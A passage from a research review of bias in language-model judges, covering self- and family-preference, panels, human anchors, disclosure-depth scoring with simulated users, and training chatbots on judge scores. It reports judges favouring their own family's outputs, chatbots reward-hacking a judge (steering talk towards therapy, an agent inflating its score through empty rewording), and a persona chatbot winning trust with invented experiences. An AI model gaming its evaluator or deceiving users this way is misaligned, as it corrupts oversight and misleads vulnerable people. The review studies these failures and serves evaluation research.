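| Chatbot B (unrelated) | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The judge rates A 0.9 points above B. The coders also rate A higher, by 0.5 points, so part of the lead is real. How much depends on how the judge's scale relates to the coders' scale. Suppose that among B's replies, the judge's rating rises by 0.8 for every extra point from the coders. An unbiased judge that gave B 3.3 would then give A 3.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.7. The judge gave A 4.2, so 0.4 points of the lead reflect the difference the coders found and 0.5 are bias.

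Two simpler comparisons would overstate the bias. Comparing the judge's scores for A and B would count the whole 0.9 difference as bias. Comparing the judge with the coders on A alone would give 0.7, but some of that gap is not specific to A, because the judge also rates B higher than the coders do.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use a regression to make this calculation for many judges at once. In words, their model is:

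judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias + adjustment for the quality being rated + error

The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the text, and the family term only when another model from the judge's family did. In the example, the 0.5 would be self-bias if the judge and chatbot A were the same model, and family bias if they were different models from the same developer.

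When a judge picks the better of two responses, there is a simpler measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, call it the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

DBG = judge's win rate for its own responses − gold win rate for the same responses

The gold judgements combined the votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own responses to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time. The gold win rate for Qwen was 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points, meaning that it favoured its own responses slightly less often than the gold judgements did. Comparing Qwen's judgements only with Llama's would have made Qwen look slightly biased towards itself, because Llama preferred Qwen's responses in 50.0% of the same pairs.

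The gold judgements are themselves model output, and they agreed with human annotators on 74 of the 100 pairs checked. The overall win rates were still similar, at 66% and 63%, because many of the disagreements cancelled out.

A high DBG score can also reflect incompetence rather than bias. Chen and colleagues report a score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B when paired with Llama-3.1-70B, and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B, and conclude that larger models are less biased. But a judge that chose at random would give itself a win rate of 50%. If the gold win rate for so weak a model were 8%, random choice alone would produce a DBG score of 42. Small models may therefore score high mostly because they can't tell good responses from bad ones.

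### Three experiments that found bias

Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, answer 596 prompts and then rate all the answers. Three trained people rated each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. After accounting for the human ratings, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

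The biases were small. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the self-bias was roughly 0.02. A bias of that size could reverse the order of two nearly equal models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this dataset, but it wouldn't make a poor model score as well as a good one.

Noise in the human ratings makes the regression's estimated slope too shallow, so real quality gets counted as bias. If noisy coding had reduced the slope in the worked example from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected score for chatbot A would have been 3.5 and the apparent bias 0.7 instead of 0.5. Alpha among the human raters averaged only 0.28, though the team got similar results when it replaced their ratings with scores from unrelated models. Noise could be a serious problem for intimacy ratings, because trained coders can disagree so much about intimacy.

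In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a quality score. They had judges from four open model families compare pairs of responses from the same four families, with each pair shown in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. No judge was shown its own responses, so any favouritism was towards other models in the judge's family.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own family by keeping the responses fixed and changing the judge. They did this because comparing how often one judge picks its own family's responses and the others' mostly measures which family writes the best responses. The table shows how often each family's responses won, with ties counting as half a win. The last two columns are in percentage points.

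| Responses from | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Family bias | Obvious statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | about 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | about 6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | about 0 |

The Qwen and Yi judges are equally biased towards their own family's responses, although the obvious statistic makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair. Qwen's responses were the strongest, so their quality justified about half of its judge's apparent favouritism. The Yi judge's favouritism was hidden because Yi's responses were the weakest.

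All four families showed some bias, and the average was 6.7 points. Adding the human verdict to the analysis hardly changed the effect in the 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed and all four judges had results. Better quality is therefore unlikely to explain the bias, although the annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48).

The team measured how predictable each response was to each judge, using the probability the judge assigned to its words. On average, each word or word fragment was about twice as probable in a response from a related model as in one from an unrelated model. Including this measure in the analysis reduced the family effect by 61%. Judges may therefore favour text that resembles what they would have written, without recognising which model wrote it. The analysis can't prove this, because something else could make a related model's text both more predictable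 and more appealing.

The judges were also unreliable. They changed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the team swapped the order of the two responses, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which protects the result from order effects but also makes any real favouritism look smaller. All four model families date from 2024.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, many of them newer. Each answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. The team treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. Each model then chose twice between its own answer and an equally good one from another model, with the order swapped, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. As a baseline, the team arbitrarily picked one of two equally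 good answers by other models and measured how often the model chose it.

| Model | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37% | 34% | +4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1% | 11% | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three had no clear bias. Some of the negative results are weak evidence of bias. An arbitrary answer should win about half of the consistent choices, so Kimi's baseline of 11% implies that it chose consistently in only about a fifth of comparisons. Claude's baseline is much higher, so its result is harder to dismiss. However, GPT-5 and Gemini determined which answers counted as equally good. If they overrate Claude's style, Claude could judge fairly and still appear biased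 against its own answers.

The choice of scoring models may also affect the results for Gemma. Yang and colleagues say they excluded models from the scoring models' families, but Gemma and Gemini, one of the scoring models, both come from Google. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, the comparisons understate Gemma's preference for its own answers, which the team estimated at 15 to 18 points.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers in *Play Favorites*, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly disfavoured its own here. The methods differ, so the bias may not have reversed between versions. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that a new judge shares its predecessor's bias.

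### Two results that look reassuring

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the subject of personal disclosure. It tests how chatbots respond to 500 prompts that involve risks to children, including some in which a child confides in the chatbot or has become emotionally dependent on it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 score the replies for safety risk, and all three are among the chatbots tested.

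The team first compared the chatbots' failure rates under each judge and under different ways of combining the judges. The chatbots' ranking stayed much the same, except when Gemini judged alone. But a regression on 7,489 individual verdicts, controlling for each judge's strictness and each chatbot's overall safety, found a bias. The odds that a judge would call a reply unacceptable were about 30% lower if the reply came from the judge's own family. A reply with a 30% chance of failing under an unrelated judge would have about a 23% chance under a related one.

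Both results can be true because the chatbots differed so much. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4, a gap too large for a seven-point bias to close. But a bias that large could easily change the order of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2, whose failure rates were between 31% and 34%. CAREBench is therefore evidence that family bias needn't invalidate a comparison, but it doesn't show that current judges are free of that bias.

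Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) report no self-preference in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. Their judges marked short factual answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with a reference answer. The team counted a case as self-preference if a model accepted its own answer and all six other judges rejected it. Among answers that didn't match the reference word for word, this happened in less than 1% of cases for three of the four models and in 5.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a rate the team considers relatively small.

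This measure has no baseline. Llama 3.1 8B may be just as lenient towards other models' answers, in which case the 5.8% isn't self-preference. The measure also misses any wrong answer that a second judge accepts. Including those accepted by up to two of the six other judges raises Llama 3.1 8B's figure to 14.8%. Still, a judge with an answer key plausibly has little room for favouritism.

### Relatives by training, and mistakes in common

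Models from different developers can also be related, because many developers train small chatbots on text written by a larger model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge related to that larger model may score the small chatbot too high, because the chatbot has learned to write like the larger model. For example, a team might train a Llama model on supportive replies written by GPT-5 and then evaluate it with another GPT model. The judge may favor the Llama model's replies because they resemble GPT-5's, even though the models' names suggest that the judge is independent. Developers often don't disclose where their training text came from, so an outsider may be unable to rule this out.

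A judge may also favour models from other families that behave like it. Awuni and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. Judges from the same family also tend to make similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, compared the errors of 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt. The correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

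These figures matter most for real users' messages, which the judge and the chatbot may misunderstand in the same way. A judge from another family is less likely to repeat the chatbot's mistake, but a correlation of 0.34 means it often will. Models from the same developer can agree almost completely, as the alpha of 0.98 among OpenAI's models on privacy ratings suggests.

### From helpfulness to intimacy

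A limited search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that tests for family bias in scores for disclosure, intimacy or empathy. The studies above mostly measure which answer judges prefer, so their results apply only partly to these scores.

The bias could probably affect ratings of intimacy at least as much as ratings of helpfulness. It was smallest when judges had an answer key, and in *Play Favorites* most models showed more self-bias on open-ended questions than on summaries, which a judge can check against the original text. Intimacy has no answer key, so the question-answering study is the least relevant of the five.

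The direction of the bias is much harder to predict, because a high intimacy score isn't necessarily favourable. If a team treats warmth as a virtue, a biased judge should give higher scores to models from its own family. If the team is looking for replies that encourage dependence, as in CAREBench, the same bias would lower the scores. If the judge only has to rate how intimate a reply is, neither a high nor a low score favours the chatbot. Familiarity might still affect the rating, because a phrase that the judge finds predictable, such as "Thank you for trusting me with this", could seem either typical of an intimate conversation or routine.

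A bias of 3 to 8 percentage points in how often a response wins also can't be converted into points on a five-point intimacy scale.

A direct test with simulated users would take little effort. A team could give models from four families the same 100 character descriptions, each with a secret and a reason for hiding it, and have every model write the disclosure in its own words. A judge from each family would score all 400 messages. The team would then check, as Awuni and colleagues did, whether each family's messages score higher with that family's judge. Coders who didn't know which model wrote each message could show whether any of the higher scores were deserved.

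### A judge from another family

The easiest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to any of the chatbots being compared. If the chatbots are Claude and GPT models, the judge could be a Gemini model. This removes the direct favouritism, provided that neither chatbot was trained on Gemini's output, but Gemini has biases of its own. It may also apply the codebook less accurately, which could outweigh the benefit of using an unrelated judge. In CAREBench's comparison of three judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least stable and agreed least with the human annotators.

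A judge from the chatbot's model family biases a comparison less when every text it scores comes from that family. If a team compares two versions of one chatbot, and the judge adds the same bonus to both versions' scores, the bonus cancels out. It won't cancel out if the newer version writes more like the judge than the older one did.

Changing the prompt or the text can also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on five separate qualities and decide by majority vote. They report that this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both responses in the same style before judging. In one comparison, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting is a bad idea for intimacy scores, because a message's intimacy depends largely on how the person phrased it.

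### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges reduces favouritism but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges adds 8.4 points to the score of a chatbot from its own family, as the Gemma judge did, the average still rises by 2.8 points. Adding a judge from every chatbot's family balances these bonuses only if they are equally large. With Awuni and colleagues' four judges, Gemma would still have an advantage over Llama of just over one point. When one judge in a panel came from the same family as one of the two chatbots being compared, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a panel with judges from all four families.

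Panels are also much smaller than they look, because judges make many of the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* uses a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth, where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 21 judges and an average correlation of 0.36, this gives 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 votes. By the same formula, three judges from one family with a correlation of 0.53 would be worth about 1.5 votes, and three from different families with a correlation of 0.34 would be worth about 1.8, so mixing families would add only about 0.3 votes.

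A panel of judges doesn't always beat its best member. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families labelled how pairs of sentences relate. Together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes and did not do meaningfully better than the best judge alone. Neither task is much like rating intimacy. If judges from every family mistake therapy vocabulary for depth, combining them in a panel won't correct the error.

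Some teams weight the judges by how well their labels match people's. The CAREBench team gave 70% of the weight to Claude Opus 4.6, 25% to GPT-5.4 and 5% to Gemini, which raised agreement with the human labels from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.55. But one judge then dominates, and the two chatbots with the lowest failure rates were both Claude models. When the team removed Opus from the panel as a check, Opus 4.6 still had a relatively low failure rate.

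### Human anchors

Human labels are the only remedy that works for all three kinds of text, because they can reveal an error that every model shares. The team needs a random sample of texts from each chatbot and coders who don't know which chatbot was involved. A sample from only one chatbot would show how generously the judge scores, but not whether it scores more generously for chatbots from its own model family.

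The sample doesn't have to be huge. Suppose the gap between the judge's score and the coders' score has a standard deviation of one point across texts. With 200 texts from each chatbot, the team could estimate how much higher the judge scores one chatbot than the other, relative to the coders, to within about 0.2 points. That is enough to detect the half-point bias in the worked example, but not a bias of 0.1. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bias from the judge's scores, and estimating the correction separately for related and unrelated chatbots to make it more precise.

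For real users' messages, this is the correction described in the previous section, applied to each chatbot separately. It works whether the error comes from the judge's criteria for intimacy or from a chatbot steering the conversation towards what the judge overrates. The result still depends on whose labels the team uses. If the related chatbot writes in a style that only coder B finds intimate, the judge could look biased towards that chatbot by coder A's labels and fair by coder B's.

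## Using disclosure scores to select, compare or train replies

A team that only wants to measure disclosure can correct for a judge's bias afterwards with a random sample of human labels. Correction is harder when the scores are used to select messages for an experiment or to train a chatbot, because the judge's mistakes then change the text itself.

### Rewriting messages until the judge accepts them

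*Beyond Small Talk* introduces TraDE, a method for testing whether a chatbot's reply depends on what the user disclosed earlier in the conversation. In real conversations, people who have disclosed a lot have often also talked longer and about other topics, so it's hard to tell which of these affected the reply. TraDE therefore uses simulated users whose messages follow a planned sequence of depths, for example from small talk to a painful secret. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, writes the messages, and Phi-4 judges how deep each one is.

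Phi-4 applies the scoring rule described in the first section, which combines judgements of informational, cognitive and emotional disclosure. In TraDE, the four possible scores become four levels:

| Level | What the level is meant to contain | What Phi-4 has to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public facts and small talk | No disclosure of any kind |
| 2 | Preferences, habits, daily life | At least one kind, none of it deep |
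| 3 | Experiences and relationships that matter to the person | Exactly one kind that is deep |
| 4 | Shame, fear, regret | Two or three kinds that are deep |

The top two levels differ only in how many kinds of disclosure are deep, which isn't quite the same as how private the message is.

If Phi-4 puts a message at the wrong level, Qwen gets feedback and tries again, up to 12 times. If every attempt fails, a program keeps one of them so that the conversation can continue. At levels 1, 2 and 4, at least 99.7% of messages reached the planned level. At level 3, only 76.6% did, and messages needed 6.3 attempts on average. Nearly all the failures were one level off, slightly more often too deep than too shallow. The rule probably explains this, because it is hard to make a message more personal without adding a feeling or a thought.

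The team then repeated the process with GPT-4.1 as the judge, using 882 messages in each run.

| | Phi-4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the planned level, all messages | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| Level 1 | 100% | 88.5% |
| Level 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Level 3 | 76.2% | 71.0% |
| Level 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Average attempts at level 1 | 1.69 | 5.00 |
| Average attempts at level 4 | 2.25 | 1.21 |

Level 3 was the hardest with both judges, so the difficulty isn't specific to Phi-4. The judges differed most clearly at level 1, where the definition includes public facts about oneself but the scoring rule allows no disclosure at all. In one sample conversation, the user tells the chatbot in a level 1 message what their parents do for a living. GPT-4.1 probably counts many such facts as shallow informational disclosure, which would put them at level 2.

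Because each judge's feedback led Qwen to write different messages, these percentages don't measure how often the two judges agree. They don't measure accuracy either, because they only show how often Qwen managed to satisfy the judge within 12 attempts. A judge that ignored the message and picked one of the four levels at random would do better than both:

1 − 0.75¹² ≈ 0.97

The team doesn't claim that the two judges are equally accurate. It chose Phi-4 mainly because running the model on its own computers avoids fees and makes the experiment easier to repeat. To compare the judges properly, the team could have both judges and trained coders who don't know the planned levels label the messages that Phi-4 accepted.

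Retrying until the judge accepts a message also concentrates the judge's mistakes in the accepted messages. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 76.6% within 12 attempts would mean that Phi-4 accepted about 11% of individual attempts at level 3. If it wrongly accepted 5% of the attempts that belonged at another level, about 40% of the accepted messages would be at the wrong level. This is only a rough illustration, because Qwen received feedback and the attempts therefore weren't independent.

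### What TraDE found

The main experiments tested Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each chatbot received the same kind of message after different disclosure histories, and judges scored its replies on 26 behaviours. The history made a significant difference in 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%). It most often affected whether the chatbot accepted or challenged the user's account of a situation.

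Changing only the deepest disclosure, or the order of the disclosures, had little effect. Effects were more common when the user both disclosed more deeply and did so over more turns. Of 38 differences present at the end of a deep episode, 30 remained after four shallow messages, although the median effect had shrunk to 58% of its original size. In one conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol brought up the user's panic attacks again when the user mentioned having to find the instructions for a project.

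The team also compared eight chatbots with human supporters in ESConv, a collection of 1,300 emotional support conversations. All eight scored higher than the people on empathy, validation and agreement. The paper reports that chatbots and people differed most consistently in how they adjusted when disclosure became shallower again. Sample size may partly explain this, since 202 human conversations matched the pattern of falling depth and only 39 matched the pattern of rising depth, which makes real differences harder to detect when depth rises.

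In this study, Phi-4 judged the depth of the users' messages, was one of the chatbots tested, and was one of the three judges that scored the replies. The other two judges, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, were also among the chatbots tested. Favouritism is a limited problem for the main experiments, because they compare each chatbot with itself after different histories. Phi-4's role as depth judge is a more serious concern. Because the messages had passed its test of depth, Phi-4 may have responded to the planned levels more strongly than other chatbots did. The comparison with human supporters is also less reliable, because if all three judges overrate machine-written reassurance, the scores of all eight chatbots would be too high.

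### The best of twelve

TraDE keeps the first message that fits the planned level. Another common method is to generate several candidates and keep the one the judge scores highest. The judge's errors matter especially here, because a message can score high either because it is deep or because the judge overrated it.

Suppose a team generates 12 disclosures and keeps the one that a judge scores as deepest. The scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Of that variance, 0.36 comes from true depth and 0.64 from errors unrelated to it, so the scores correlate with true depth at 0.6. If everything follows a normal distribution, the highest of the 12 scores will be 1.63 on average. The true depth of the chosen message will be much lower:

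0.36 × 1.63 = 0.59

The other 1.04 points are error. The selection did help, since a message chosen at random would have an average depth of 0, though a perfect judge would have chosen one with a depth of about 0.98. But the judge's score makes the improvement look nearly three times as large as it is.

A sensible team would ask a second judge to check. If that judge is equally accurate and its errors correlate with the first judge's at r, its average score for the chosen message will be 0.59 + r × 1.04:

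| Second judge | Average score for the chosen message |
|---|---|
| Independent errors (r = 0) | 0.59 |
| r = 0.34 | 0.94 |
| r = 0.8 | 1.42 |
| The same errors (r = 1) | 1.63 |

A second judge estimates the improvement correctly if its errors are independent of the first judge's. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the second judge appears to confirm 87% of the improvement, when only 36% of it is real. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.34 between judges from different model families, so even a judge from another family could overstate the improvement.

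Generating more candidates widens the gap between the top score and the message's true depth. With 100 candidates instead of 12, the average top score rises to 2.51 and the true depth to 0.90, so the score overstates depth by 1.61 points.

### Comparing chatbots by what people tell them

Depth scores can also support a claim that one chatbot gets people to open up more than another. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations in which 170 people discussed their real career worries with one of three chatbots. One chatbot had an invented background and a story about overcoming a similar problem, another made brief, generic remarks about itself, and the third had no instructions to disclose anything. All three ran on GPT-4o.

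GPT-4o also scored every turn by users and chatbots, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation. Its scale for disclosure had four levels:

- **0:** nothing about the speaker
- **1:** surface facts, such as a job title
- **2:** a concrete experience or difficulty, perhaps with mild worry
- **3:** highly personal and vulnerable information, such as a mental health struggle or being fired

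Oh and colleagues counted scores of 2 or 3 as deep. They tested a separate rubric for the quality of the invented personas, but reported no comparison of the depth scores with human labels. If GPT-4o's output was still unreadable after several tries, the program entered a 0, so a technical failure looked the same as a turn with no disclosure.

They used the scores to calculate how often a user disclosed something deep right after the chatbot did. The last two columns give the average depth of users' turns in the introductory chat, which was the same for everyone, and in the main chat.

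| Chatbot | Deep user turns after a deep chatbot turn | Deep user turns after other chatbot turns | Average user depth, introduction | Average user depth, main chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented story | 62.0% | 24.9% | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| Generic remarks | 42.5% | 45.4% | 1.59 | 1.11 |
| No disclosure | none to measure | 37.7% | 1.54 | 0.90 |

The scores give no sign that the invented persona made people disclose more overall. People who talked to the chatbot with this persona disclosed the least deeply on average. They had also scored lowest in the introduction, and their average then fell by 0.61, almost the same as the 0.64 fall among people whose chatbot disclosed nothing. Oh and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the first row that the persona strengthens reciprocity, meaning that disclosure by the chatbot leads to disclosure by the user.

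Part of the gap between 62.0% and 24.9% arises because users rarely disclosed anything deep after the persona chatbot's other turns. They may have been asking about its story, and a question such as "How did you get the promotion?" scores 0. Timing could also contribute. If the chatbot told its story early, while users were still explaining their own problems, deep turns from the chatbot and the user would follow one another without either causing the other. Oh and colleagues could test this by comparing turns at the same point in the conversation.

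The study's main result doesn't depend on GPT-4o's scores. In a questionnaire, people rated their bond with the persona chatbot at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for the one that made generic remarks and 2.9 for the one that disclosed nothing. But they had chosen their persona from a list of five, which may have made it feel more relevant.

### Simulated users who have to be won over

Real participants are expensive, so some researchers compare chatbots by how much a simulated user discloses to them. According to *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), simulated users are often too cooperative, so a chatbot can do well just by asking a lot of questions.

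Their remedy is a "disclosure gate", which makes the simulated user's openness depend on how the chatbot behaves. Each simulated user has a list of possible disclosures, sorted into surface facts, feelings and core vulnerabilities. Five ordered gates control access to the list. Surface facts become available when the chatbot asks a relevant question or continues the topic naturally. Feelings become available once it has accurately reflected or named a feeling without judging it or rushing to advice. Core vulnerabilities become available only after the chatbot has done this for at least two consecutive exchanges and then responded well to a disclosure about feelings. The user may still choose not to disclose anything.

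Lecturing the user closes one gate and makes the user more guarded. A bland reply such as "I see" sends the user back to the second gate from any higher one, so at the top gate it closes three. Real people could plausibly withdraw more after a lecture than after a bland reply.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of simulated user to compare 28 chatbots. DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled what each reply did and how deep each user message was, and a program worked out the deepest disclosure the chatbot had earned. This earned depth was a poor guide to the chatbots' overall quality, correlating only 0.25 with a ranking from a panel of three judges. The share of replies that opened a gate correlated 0.94 with the same ranking. Depth has only three values here, so many chatbots may have had similar results. The 0.94 may also be too high, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled the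 replies and was one of the judges.

The choice of simulated user also affects the scores. When Liu, He and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play the user, the ranking of 12 chatbots barely changed, but every chatbot's score went up. A team that compared its new chatbot's score with one obtained using a different simulated user could therefore report an improvement that came entirely from the change in simulated user.

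In the real conversations available for training the simulator, raters judged the companion chatbot's behaviour good only 2.28% of the time, so the designers had to use their own rules to generate most examples of a good chatbot earning a deep disclosure. A chatbot that reaches the core has behaved as the theory recommends, but only conversations with real people can show whether people open up for the same reasons.

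### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning, a chatbot writes replies, a judge scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. A limited search found no published example of a chatbot trained directly on disclosure or intimacy scores, but companies don't always publish what they reward.

Researchers can learn something about those rewards without access to the developer's training process. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward that would best explain a chatbot's behaviour in real companion conversations. This could show that a chatbot behaves as if its developer had rewarded disclosure, but it couldn't prove that the developer did, because training for longer conversations might produce much the same behaviour.

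*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a useful way to think about the risk:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random noise

When a team picks the highest-scoring of 12 messages, bias and noise both inflate the winning score. Over thousands of training examples, much of the noise averages out, but a consistent bias keeps pushing the chatbot in the same direction. For example, if the judge overrates any mention of therapy, the chatbot could learn to steer every conversation towards therapy, even when it is irrelevant.

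Such a chatbot would be over-optimising the judge's score, which means the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows this happening on school mathematics problems. The judge, a small Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, was given the correct answer to each problem and scored solutions from 1 to 5. Its scores rose sharply during training, but accuracy on new problems peaked early. A judge of intimacy has no correct answer to check against, so it would probably be at least as easy to exploit, although a larger judge should be harder to exploit.

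In the same experiment, two changes to the training prevented most of the damage. One penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. The other, gradient regularization, steers training away from solutions where a small change to the model would change the reward a lot, and it gave the better final accuracy. A weaker judge with gradient regularization led to the same result as a stronger judge without it. But neither method changes the judge's definition of depth, so if that definition is wrong from the start, they will mostly limit how far the chatbot follows it.

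According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a small bias in a judge can become a fixed rule in the model trained on its scores. Doubts that several judges share can turn into refusals, even when a jury of judges does the scoring. For disclosure, a judge's slight preference for messages that name an emotion might produce a chatbot that asks "How did that make you feel?" after every remark.

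Checking the judge before training isn't enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of software agents that improve themselves, researchers tuned a judge's prompt until it matched 80% of human labels on 15 code repositories. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched 51.9%. If each repository counts once, the judge matched the human labels on only 16 of the 39 repositories it hadn't been tuned on, or 41%. The study also describes an agent that raised its score with a wording change that added no substance.

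Training also makes the text the judge scores differ from the text it was checked on, because the chatbot's replies keep changing. A team would need trained coders to label a new random sample periodically, without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge's scores keep rising but the coders' don't, the team should stop training.

### Whether more disclosure helps the user

Training a chatbot on a judge's disclosure scores would be questionable even if the judge measured depth perfectly, because the chatbot would learn to get people to disclose more, and that isn't always good for them.

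An example in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) shows how a reward for deep disclosure could favour the wrong reply. The paper's method trains chatbots with a simulated user who may end the conversation, which is closely related to training on disclosure. In the example, the user wishes the world would blow up tomorrow. One chatbot jokes about watching the fireworks together, and the user then says that life doesn't feel worth living. The other asks whether something awful has happened, and the user complains about a week of overtime. The joke would get the higher depth score. The user's estimated risk of leaving was also lower after the joke (0.14) than after the question (0.22). This is one hand-picked exchange with a simulated user.

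People can get better help when they disclose more. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts can be directed to support, and advice about a job is better when the adviser knows why the last one ended. But the company running the chatbot may store what people say, and they may later regret having said it. *When Chatbots Accommodate* cites earlier research suggesting that distress can get worse when replies mirror a person's feelings without challenging them. A chatbot that does this might draw increasingly painful disclosures because it is making the person feel worse.

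Under the guidelines in *The Rise of AI Companions*, a message that reveals the user's vulnerability counts as high self-disclosure whether the person feels relieved or more upset after sending it, so the labels can't distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues' survey found a stronger link between companionship use and lower well-being among people who disclosed more. This doesn't show that disclosure harmed them, because people who are already struggling may both confide more and feel worse.

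A better test would randomly assign people to chatbots that invite more or less disclosure. Researchers could then ask about participants' mood after each conversation, their contact with friends or professionals, and, a few weeks later, whether they regret what they disclosed. Asking how close people feel to the chatbot wouldn't be enough, because the persona chatbot in the career study got the highest ratings for its bond with users by telling them about experiences it never had. Oh and colleagues warn that in more sensitive settings the same technique could create undue trust and discourage people from seeking professional help.
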